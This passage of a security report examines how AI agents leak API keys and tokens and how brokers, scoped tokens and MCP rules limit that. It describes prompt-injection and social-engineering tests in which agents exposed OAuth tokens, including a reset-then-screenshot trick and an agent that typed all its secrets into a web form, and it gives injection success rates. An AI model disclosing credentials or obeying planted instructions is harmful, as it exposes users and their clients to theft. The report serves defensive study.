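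A few days of exposure gave the attacker three weeks' use of the API key. The agent made the theft easy, but the broken login had already given the attacker the same access as the agent's owner, and a more guarded model would not have changed that. The extra SSH key also matters because, if METR had cancelled the API key but left the server running, the attacker could have returned for whatever credentials the researcher put there next.

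Nobody noticed for so long partly because heavy use was normal. METR's staff run large evaluations and are used to seeing errors about exceeding usage limits, many of them spurious. At the time, the internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The credits were free, so no bill drew attention to the use, and that kind of key could not be given a spending limit. Staff eventually realised that no evaluation explained the increase and traced it to the researcher's server. They revoked the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and later added spending alerts to keys where they could. The researcher had no access to the keys for unreleased models, which METR keeps behind separate barriers. METR's investigation found that the attacker had taken only the one key. The theft used a great deal of credit but, as far as METR can tell, disclosed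 no sensitive information.

### Accidental leaks in published skills

The NordLayer and METR cases show how a key gets out but not how often. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a count for skills. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. A keyword search removed the 8,343 that contained no sign of a credential. They then checked the rest for instructions or code that appeared to send, store or print one, which left 3,156 candidates.

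The researchers put each candidate skill in its own isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fake keys that carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could trace any that surfaced. They ran each skill three times on a task taken from its description, and three times on outside content that contained a planted instruction to reveal the key. They flagged 1,427 skills that leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked runs. Sending a key to the service that issued it is normal use, so three of the researchers then read the documentation of each flagged skill. They judged 907 skills benign, 437 vulnerable through negligence and 83 malicious.

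Chen and colleagues found 1,708 separate issues in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They sorted the issues into ten patterns, four negligent and six malicious.

| Pattern | Type | What it covers | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Negligent | Keys in console logs, debug output or service responses | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Negligent | Keys written into code, documentation or configuration files | 249 |
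| Insecure storage | Negligent | Keys passed in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Negligent | Keys left behind in command histories, caches or temporary files | 5 |
| Remote exploitation | Malicious | Backdoors through which an outsider can run commands | 176 |
| Defence evasion | Malicious | Encoding that hides code from scanners | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Malicious | Theft of environment variables or SSH keys, and social engineering | 28 |
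| Data exfiltration | Malicious | Keyloggers and transfers to an attacker's address | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Malicious | Cryptocurrency mining on the user's machine | 4 |
| Persistence | Malicious | Ways for an attacker to keep access | 1 |

Debug logging is the most common way that keys and tokens are exposed. Information exposure accounts for 1,007 of the 1,708 issues (59%), and for 73.5% of the 1,371 negligent ones. One skill for Google's office software printed its access and refresh tokens to standard output, and the harness passed them to the model. The researchers confirmed in their sandbox that a planted instruction could then extract them. A developer who tests such a skill as an ordinary program would see nothing wrong.

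Not all of the 1,708 issues are leaked keys. Most of the malicious ones are backdoors and disguises, and only 40 fall under credential compromise or data exfiltration, although an outsider with a backdoor can take any key the program can read. The fake keys show what a skill would expose if it had a real one, not whether any user has lost a key. The 3.1% also counts a skill that nobody installs the same as a popular one. The researchers probably missed some leaks, because their code analysis followed a key only within a single function and each sandbox run stopped after 120 seconds.

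Chen and colleagues also classed 397 of the 520 skills, or 76.3%, as leaking through a combination of written instructions and code, and argued that neither alone reveals the problem. In one malicious example, the instructions advertise weather forecasts while the code reads the user's credential file and sends it to an attacker. A code scanner might not distinguish this skill from the many legitimate programs that read a key and contact a server, and the instructions mention only a weather service. The study's filtering supports a slightly weaker claim, that scanning code can find many suspect skills, but the instructions are then needed to decide whether a skill is meant to do what its code does. The check on written instructions kept only 309 skills, so at least 88 of the 397 came to the researchers' attention through their code alone.

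Of the 107 skills with hardcoded credentials, 72% had notes in their change history that mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants spread insecure habits, but they do not report how many of the other skills had similar notes, which they would need to support this claim. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, found them in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code's help, against a baseline of 1.5% (2026 report, quoted in Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code*). This is only a correlation, since the people and projects that use Claude Code may differ in other ways. GitGuardian also counted 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for MCP.

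After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hardcoded credentials. But deleting a key from a public project does not remove it from forks, which are independent copies that anyone can make. More than 50 forks still held keys that the original authors had deleted, and a deleted key keeps working unless it is revoked.

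### Leaks in the code of MCP servers

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 10,655 MCP servers without running it. The study's tool looks for a path from a source, where a program obtains something sensitive, to a sink, where someone else could see it. A source might be a password in the code or a private file, and a sink might be a log, an outgoing web request or the value that a tool returns to the model. The tool found sensitive information in 6,657 servers and a path to a sink in 1,317, or 12.4% of the total. The rate was above 10% in all five programming languages and highest in Java, at 19.1%.

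The researchers checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but a sample of only flagged servers cannot contain a leak that the tool overlooked. There is good evidence that the tool is usually right when it flags a server, but no evidence about how many leaks it misses.

Yan and colleagues emphasise that an MCP server can leak a secret without making a network request, because the harness forwards whatever a tool returns, including error messages, to the model. Their counts, however, mostly concern data written to a log or the screen. The rule for keys and passwords written this way matched 1,110 servers, and the rule for personal details matched 628. The rule that tracks sensitive data into a web request matched 43 servers, and the rule that tracks it into a tool's return value matched 10. A log line exposes a key to everyone who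 can read the log, but it does not by itself put the key in the model's context.

The 12.4% includes leaks of email addresses and phone numbers as well as credentials. One of the paper's three case studies is a server that puts its API key in the header of an outgoing request, which is how programs normally use an API key. Yan and colleagues count this as a leak because the key leaves the machine, but it is not credential theft as defined here if the request goes to the service that issued the key. Chen and colleagues excluded declared uses of a key, looked only for credentials, and tested their candidates in a running agent. For these reasons, the 12.4% does not show that MCP servers leak four times as often as skills.

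### Persuading the agent to give up a key

A negligent skill often becomes dangerous only when an outsider exploits it. Of the 437 negligent skills in the study by Chen and colleagues, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs but did leak when the agent read planted text. These skills, more than half of the total, left a key where a deceived agent could reach it. This result measures how many skills a simple attack can exploit with one particular agent, not how often attackers try or how other agents would respond to the same text.

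Evidence on agents outside the laboratory comes from single cases, such as METR's, and demonstrations, such as Okta's. In one test that Kirk and Daly describe, an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had full access to its user's computer, including Apple's password store. The testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which the user instructed the agent. They asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in the chat, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised the precaution and agreed to display the refresh token on the computer's screen instead. The testers then reset the agent, which erased its record of what was on the screen, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent a screenshot showing the token to the chat. Each request looked fairly harmless on its own, and the reset removed the context that would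 have connected them.

In another test, the agent supplied a refresh token for a Gmail account on request. Immediately after exposing the token, it correctly warned that posting it in Telegram was a security risk and that the user should revoke it.

One agent in Okta's tests disclosed its credentials although nobody was trying to get them. Told to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business, it put all its passwords, API keys and tokens into the email address box. That agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model designed to work without the usual restrictions. Agents built on Claude often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious afterwards, and one refused to provide code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. Kirk told IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* that anyone trying to trick an agent has to work "long and slow".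 Okta, which sells products for managing agents' access, doesn't report how many attempts were made or how many succeeded, so its tests show that these failures can happen with both weak and strong models, but not how often.

### Malicious components and stolen keys

A hostile skill or package runs with the permissions of the user who installed it, so it does not have to deceive the agent. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills in their sample, about one in 205. According to MITRE, security researchers demonstrated a skill in January 2026 on a public registry for OpenClaw that contained a hidden prompt and could run any code on the machine of a user who installed it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that a criminal campaign known as FakeGit set up about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects, more than 800 of which posed as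 AI skills or MCP servers. These figures count what criminals published, not how many people installed it or how many keys they lost.

Malware has also begun to exploit coding agents. Techzine reports that a group called TeamPCP has compromised packages in public software registries since March 2026, and that its malware hides files in the folders from which AI assistants automatically load their settings. If a developer installs such a package and later opens an assistant, the assistant may run the attacker's scripts. Sonar analysed related malware that searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths where developers commonly keep credentials.

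On 8 September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that a suspected financially motivated attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot to build a group of cooperating agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The agents fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that their traffic came from the victim's own addresses.

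Google separately found a criminal server running a system called "Recon", which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a live dashboard where the operators could sort the secrets and check that they worked. According to SecurityBrief US, the same Google report found that some password-stealing programs now look for coding assistants' configuration files, where API keys may be stored in plain text, and that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Google's numbers measure a thriving trade in stolen credentials rather than leaks from agents. In both cases the attackers used agents to collect secrets, and the total of 23,800 does not separate keys exposed by an agent from keys taken from a web server or an old code repository.

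Thieves want AI keys partly to fund more theft. Bitsight, a security company, found a seller offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for its scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this, according to Help Net Security. Amazon later described agents that stole API keys from AI applications exposed to the internet for about a month, starting on 3 October 2026. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to make the model requests needed for further thefts. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents' own records named hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

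## Keeping credentials out of the model's context

METR's attacker got an API key by asking an agent for it. A model can disclose anything in its context, but no request can extract a key it has never seen, so security engineers advise keeping credentials out of the context. A service needs a credential only when it receives a request, and an ordinary program can attach the credential at that point. A separate component, called a credential broker, can therefore hold the credential so that the model never sees it.

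### What models do with passwords they hold

Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, measured how often models give account details to the wrong party. They gave an agent the details of an invented account, a link and a request to sign in. Half of the 512 links led to phishing pages, and they counted a leak only when account data reached one of those pages. All seven models leaked data. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19.9% of the phishing cases, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in 76.7%. The rates fell when the agent was asked only to sort an inbox, not to sign in, to 1.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 also left 88.3% of the legitimate requests in that inbox undone.

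Telling the models to be careful had mixed effects. A written policy to release account data only to trusted destinations reduced GPT-5.6-luna's leak rate by 31.3 percentage points and helped it finish more legitimate tasks. The same policy reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate by 10.5 points, but also reduced its task completion rate by 56.3 points. Giving GPT-5-mini the official address and telling it to compare lowered its leak rate on the sign-in task from 71.9% to 22.4%.

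Strict scoring accounts for part of these rates. Ahmed and colleagues treated a page at the correct address as unauthorised if the connection was unencrypted. Opus 4.8 submitted data in 90.6% of those cases, against 9.4% for misspelled addresses, and unencrypted pages account for a little over a third of its leaks on the sign-in task. But a short program can apply the researchers' definition of an authorised destination, which is the official address over a valid encrypted connection. Given a correct list of addresses, a program that held the password and checked the destination itself would have refused all eight kinds of deceptive page in the test.

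Training a model to refuse does not remove the problem either. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that an attacker can search for the attempts that get through.

For most of an agent's work, only the request needs the credential. To look up a hearing date, the model has to know that the client database exists and what it can ask for, but not the token's value. Setup and debugging are harder. Installing a new service may require the agent to put a key in its configuration, and investigating a failed login may involve inspecting the token. A broker could do some of this by writing the key into the configuration file, or by reporting a token's scope and expiry without showing the token.

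Even when a credential is left out of the prompt, an agent's tools can bring it into the model's context. NordLayer's coding assistant found production passwords in a file it had opened for another reason. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that reusable credentials should be kept out of both the model's text and everything the agent's code can read while it runs.

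### A brokered call, step by step

Suppose the lawyer again asks the assistant when Ms Adeyemi's hearing is, but the firm has moved the database token out of the harness and into a broker on a separate machine that the agent's tools cannot read.

1. The model writes a tool call that names an operation, "look up hearing date", and a client, "Adeyemi". The call contains no token and no network address.
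2. The harness forwards the call to the broker and adds the user's identity. It takes the identity from the lawyer's login, because an attacker may have influenced anything the model wrote.
3. The broker checks the call against fixed rules. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the destination, the type of request, the form of its arguments, the amount of data and the user's own entitlement. The firm's rules let a lawyer on the case read one record but would refuse a request for the whole client list.
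4. The broker attaches a read-only token and sends the request to the database's address, which it takes from its own settings. If the model could choose the address, a planted instruction could make the broker deliver the token to an attacker.
5. The database replies to the broker, which removes login headers, cookies and links that contain access codes. It also searches the reply for the token, which is easy because it knows the exact string. It can then cut the reply down to the hearing date, so that Ms Adeyemi's bank details and lowest settlement never enter the context.
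6. The harness adds the cleaned reply to the context, and the model answers the lawyer. The broker records which connection it used, what it decided and a reference number that links the entry to the harness's transcript.

If the query fails and the database repeats the token in its error message, the broker removes the token before the message reaches the model or the transcript. A broker that searches only for the exact token would miss one that the database had encoded differently, so the tool that prints the token is still worth fixing.

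*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker for nine production agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, and another agent's configuration file, which held all its credentials, was open to every program on the machine. A small proxy, a program that passes on requests for another program, now runs in its own container beside each agent. The agent sends requests without a key to a local address, and the proxy adds the key, limits how often the agent may call and how much it may send, and forwards requests only to approved services. An attacker who took over the agent could still send requests through the proxy but could not copy the keys. Maiti is a vice-president at Commure, a healthcare technology firm, and helped to build the system the paper assesses.

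### The vault experiments

Kenney and colleagues describe how a credential leads to harm in five stages:

- **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, source file or tool definition.
- **Propagation:** the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages copy it.
- **Trigger:** a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
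- **Execution:** a token with broad permissions authorises reading, writing or deletion.
- **Persistence:** a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the original session.

They argue that a vault, their term for a broker and its store of secrets, eliminates introduction and propagation by design because the agent has nothing to copy. They add that holding the secret centrally does not by itself address execution or persistence. This slightly understates the protection a vault gives, since an attacker cannot replay a token they never obtained.

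All five authors work at Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. The vault represents each outside service as a "connector" with a fixed address and a stored secret. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the secret to requests to that address. On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two sets of fixed checks inside the sandbox where agent code runs. One set used a connector to GitHub and the other used one to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of every check beforehand.

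In the GitHub run, the code requested the account's details without supplying a credential, and the request succeeded. The code then contacted two echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and neither returned a credential. OpenAI's service rejected another request for lack of authentication, so the vault had not sent the GitHub token there. Across the two runs, the researchers found no secret in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and none of 12 common credential files. All 16 security checks had the expected result.

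The FRED connector failed because the vault sent the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. FRED returned an error and no secret leaked. Kenney and colleagues report this as proof that storing keys centrally does not guarantee correct settings. The failure also makes the FRED run weaker evidence that the vault sends a key only where it belongs, because a vault that never attached a key would have passed the same echo tests. Only the GitHub run showed the vault using a key at the right address and withholding it elsewhere.

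The experiments compared destinations. They did not test an agent with a vault against one that holds its own keys, and they included no prompt injection attacks on the agent. The before-and-after scores come from multiplying the authors' own 1-to-5 ratings of each threat's likelihood and impact. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, while indirect prompt injection falls from 25 to 12 and a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

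Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 chosen checks cannot show how often a vault fails. They did not test redirects, in which a server sends a request on to another address, or a connected service that an attacker has taken over. They also did not verify how the product encrypts its secrets or separates its customers. They think the most useful next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault.

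### Making a stolen token less useful

A token can still leak from a broker, a developer's laptop or an old log, but several other measures limit what a thief can do with it.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A one-hour token copied at a random moment will work for half an hour on average. With hourly tokens, METR's attacker would have had to keep going back for new ones. A broker can also tie a token to one task by requesting it when the task starts and revoking it when the task ends. Long-lived refresh tokens would undo much of this benefit, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to rotate them for public clients, programs such as desktop applications that cannot securely store a secret of their own. The server issues a new refresh token with each use and retires the old one.

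Narrowing a credential's scope limits what a thief can do with it. Storing a token in a vault doesn't by itself reduce its permissions. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and tokens for individual users instead of a shared administrator token.

A token bound to one recipient names the service it is for, and other services refuse it. This helps when a careless or malicious service receives a token and tries to use it elsewhere, but it does nothing against a thief who uses the token at the intended service. Binding the token to one key holder protects against that theft. The legitimate program keeps a private cryptographic key and signs a proof with each request, so a thief who copies the token from a log must also steal the key or take over the program that holds it.

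Revoking a stolen token ends the thief's access, but someone must first notice the theft and know which token to cancel. Kenney and colleagues advise operators to record each connector's owner, scopes, expiry date and replacement procedure, and to rehearse revocation before they need it. A broker makes replacement easier because the firm changes the token in one place, and agents that refer to the connection only by name keep working.

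Secret scanning catches keys that people paste anyway. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking recognisable credentials in chat messages, prompts, tool definitions and logs, and offering the user a connector when a credential is blocked. Memory files need scanning too, because the harness loads their contents into later contexts. Scanners work best on keys with a standard format, such as GitHub's tokens. They can miss unfamiliar keys and ordinary passwords, which may look like any other word. When a scanner finds a key in a log, the owner still has to replace it.

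### What MCP requires

The July 2026 revision of MCP applies recipient binding to agents' tools. The agent's side must name the server it wants to use when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token, even if the authorization server ignores the information. The MCP server can then check, as required, that each token was meant for it. This revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software.

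Suppose the law firm's assistant connects to one server for the client database and another, from a less careful supplier, for formatting court filings. The formatting server receives a token with every request. If it sends that token to the database server, the database server must reject the token.

The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. If the database server stores its documents with an outside company, it must get a separate token from that company's authorization server. If it forwarded the firm's token instead, the storage company would hold a token that works on the firm's own server, and might accept that token without checking whom it was meant for.

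The July changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) include a rule on client credentials, which the agent's program uses to identify itself to an authorization server. The program must store these credentials under the authorization server that issued them, never use them with a different one, and register again if the server changes. An agent may deal with many authorization servers, and in a "mix-up" attack, someone who controls one of them tries to make the agent's program hand over a code or token from an honest one. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships can span several systems, services and organisations, so the parties need to be explicit about whom they trust.

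These rules have large gaps. Authorization remains optional, and recipient binding works only if the authorization server supports it. WorkOS reports that many implementers still omit both the named recipient and the server's check. The rules do not cover locally run servers, which take their keys from the environment. Tokens are still bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it at the server it names.

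### Where Anthropic's sandboxes keep keys

In its guidance on deploying agents securely, Anthropic recommends running a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the API key to each request, so that the agent can make calls without seeing the key. The web version of Claude Code uses a similar design, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Each session runs in an isolated sandbox, while git credentials and the keys that sign code changes stay outside it. A separate proxy handles all communication with git.

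Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service, also separates the harness from the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the older arrangement, in which the agent and the code it ran were kept in the same place as the credentials. The harness now runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox has no access to the credentials. Customers can also use another company's sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox.

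These are mostly the vendor's own descriptions. Pluto Security, which tested Managed Agents, considered the vault the service's strongest security property and found that the credentials stored there never entered the sandbox. It also found that the sandbox had unrestricted outbound internet access by default. In that configuration, the vault protects the keys but not the data the agent handles.

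### Keys the agent can reach without the broker

A broker protects only the keys the operator has moved into it, and an agent with a shell may still find the others. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* warns that even with Claude Code's local sandbox on, commands can by default read the user's SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials and inherit every token in the environment. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert notes that a process that can read credentials and reach the network can do harm without permission to change anything.

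Users can close this gap with a setting that denies access to named files and variables. Another setting gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key when the request leaves. This helps with older programs that won't start without a key. On Linux, an operator can also limit the sandbox to a list of folders. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that a command that tries to open a credential file outside the list then gets a "no such file" error.

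On a rented cloud server, an agent may also be able to request credentials over the network, because many cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address that can issue credentials to programs on the machine. In the tests of Corvic's vault, requests to Google's and Amazon's metadata addresses got no answer within six seconds. The researchers rightly treat this as evidence that the sandbox could not reach these addresses during the run, not as proof of isolation.

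Pirch and colleagues tested these routes on four agents. An outsider who could message the agent obtained stored credentials and environment variables from OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox by default, but not from the other three. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so a more persistent attacker might succeed where three attempts failed.

### One target and thinner logs

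A broker that holds every key is the same kind of target as Composio, Hyperagent's connector service. Kenney and colleagues give an earlier example from June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for applications on its servers, and advised those affected to replace them. The disclosure does not establish that anyone took or used all of the secrets.

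Concentrating credentials in a broker is still usually worthwhile, because a firm can guard and monitor one small program more closely than dozens of configuration files, and the broker does not have to interpret instructions in emails or web pages. Maiti's design gives each agent its own proxy, so breaking into one exposes only that agent's keys, but the firm has more proxies to maintain. A broker also has to refuse requests when its checks fail, unlike the METR researcher's dashboard, which let everyone in.

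Removing secrets from logs makes investigation harder. An investigator who sees only that the assistant used "a token" may be unable to tell whether two suspicious requests used the same one, or whether the firm had already revoked it. Kenney and colleagues suggest keeping the connector's identifier, the policy decision and a reference number when stripping out headers, cookies and access links. The broker could also record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the token that is the same each time the token appears but does not reveal it. Qi and colleagues similarly want records complete enough for later analysis but with as little personal information as possible.

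Client data is harder to redact than keys. If the firm removes the text of outgoing emails from its logs, it may never learn whether Ms Adeyemi's settlement draft left the firm. A separate log with restricted access would keep that evidence, but it would also be another store of confidential material. The log needs protection from the agent too, since Pirch and colleagues altered log files in three of the four agents they tested. A broker that keeps its own record elsewhere gives the investigator a copy that the agent's tools cannot change.

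### Requests made with a key nobody stole

The same tests show the main limit of a broker. Three of the four agents kept their stored credentials from the attacker, but all four sent unauthorised messages. One of the three, NemoClaw, keeps its credentials where the agent cannot read them directly. Pirch and colleagues still persuaded the agent to contact outsiders, which it could do without knowing a password.

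With a broker in place, an attacker can therefore misuse the session instead of stealing the key. The broker can refuse requests that its rules cover, such as an export of every client record or an unapproved deletion. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval for transfers, deletions, bulk exports and publication outside the organisation.

However, many harmful requests look ordinary. For example, a planted email might contain an instruction to send Ms Adeyemi's settlement draft to her opponent's solicitor. The lawyer is logged in, the assistant is allowed to send mail, and law firms write to opposing solicitors every day, so the broker would attach a valid token and send the email unless its rules also covered what the message contained and who was allowed to read it.

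## Sending data out through permissions the agent already has

The law firm's access controls let the agent email Ms Adeyemi's settlement draft to the opposing solicitor because they check each request separately against a list of permissions. The agent has permission to read her file and to write to the solicitor, and the controls never check whether the email contains information from the file.

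A stricter list would not solve the problem. When the lawyer decides to make an offer, she may ask the assistant to send the same draft to the same solicitor, and the two emails could be identical. The only difference would be who wanted them sent, and neither the token nor the mail server records that.

### Hardy's compiler

The assistant would be acting as a confused deputy if it sent that email for an outsider. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system let the compiler overwrite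 the bills because it had the licence.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Checking for the name of the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until someone other than its author added the licence. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

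Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who may not write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for writing to it.

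An outsider can influence an agent in far more ways than a user could influence Tymshare's compiler, which let the user supply only a file name. An email to the law firm's assistant can contain any instruction, so its author can influence which tools run, what goes into them and in what order. *Silent Egress* adds that such an attacker does not need to know how the agent's tools work, because the model turns a plain-language request into the right call.

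It is also harder to work out whose authority an agent's action should use. The compiler's code distinguished the file name that the user typed from the one that a programmer had built in, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. An agent makes its tool calls from a context that contains both the lawyer's request and the outsider's email. Capabilities would still help with narrow tasks. If the harness let the assistant write only to Ms Adeyemi while telling her the hearing date, no planted sentence could redirect the message. But if the lawyer asks the assistant to answer the morning's mail, the recipients come from the emails themselves.

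### What a leak requires

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. He advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once, because vendors can fix their own products but not the combinations users create.

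The law firm's assistant has all three, and each is harder to remove than it looks.

Taking away private data would defeat the purpose of an assistant that works on client files. The firm could run a separate agent for web research with no access to those files, but an agent's memory of past conversations is private data too. Reading the inbox exposes an agent to untrusted content, and so does using material that users regard as trusted, such as a downloaded skill. Data can also leak without untrusted content or an attack. NordLayer's coding assistant sent production passwords to an outside AI service although nobody had planted anything.

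Outward communication looks the easiest to remove, and Willison usually recommends starting there, but it includes much more than email. A tool that loads an image or offers the user a link can also pass data to an outsider, so an agent with no sending tool may still leak data.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, divides the problem more finely. Matsuoka, of the RIKEN research centre in Japan, writes the conditions for exfiltration as

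*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*,

where ∧ means "and". *S* is access to a secret, *T* is the activation of a trigger, *A* is authority to propose or carry out an action, *E* is a permitted path out and *R* is an adversary who can receive or decode the result. If any one is missing, the attack cannot finish.

The paper is about hidden malicious behaviour that lies dormant until triggered, so the trigger need not be hostile text that arrives during the task. A rule planted in the agent's memory weeks earlier, or trained into the model, could respond to an ordinary phrase in an ordinary email. Willison's "untrusted content" covers the planted memory if one counts content from the time it was planted, but a firm that checks only what the agent reads today would miss it.

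Matsuoka also splits outward communication into authority, path and receiver. The firm could remove one kind of authority by taking away the assistant's mail tool, yet leave a path open through the chat window. The word "propose" matters because a model that can only write text may still write something that another program acts on. Restricting the receiver is a weak safeguard, since a list limited to people connected with the case would include the opposing solicitor. An accidental leak doesn't need an adversary, so *R* is necessary for an attack to succeed but not for a disclosure to happen.

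In both lists, each condition is either present or absent, but the trigger is probabilistic because a model follows some planted instructions and ignores others.

### How often models now follow planted instructions

The best objection to these concerns is that newer models seldom follow injected instructions. In a benchmark of indirect prompt injection run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus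 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser.

OpenAI's results also look good, though less so for indirect attacks, the kind that reaches an inbox. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded in August 2026. OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, given in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, imply success rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones.

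Independent tests show that the best models have improved, but differ on how much. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that on Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks with attacks modelled on real cases. Gemini 4 Carbon failed in 2.4% of its tests, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6%, Opus 5 in 10.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3%, and the average over the original 21 models was 34.9%. Opus 5's failure rate was five times its rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. PromptArmor, a security company, presents its high success rates as a strength of the test, and Anthropic chose what to put in its own system card.

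An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this formula's predictions with published results for Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from the Opus 5 system card.

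| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

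The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because attacks almost never work in some scenarios and succeed early in others. Even so, the risk for Opus 5 was ten times higher with 15 attempts than with one. An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. If the benchmark rate of 0.2% per attempt held for real mailboxes, someone who sent one email to each of 10,000 firms would expect about 20 successes. Nobody has shown that it does, and most criminals may do worse than the skilled people who write benchmark attacks.

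An agent's resistance to attack depends on the setting as well as the model. Opus 4.6, which often failed when operating a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Some of the protection comes from software around the model. Anthropic found that improved safeguards cut successful attacks on its browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4% with Opus 4.5. A firm that runs the model in its own harness may not get those safeguards.

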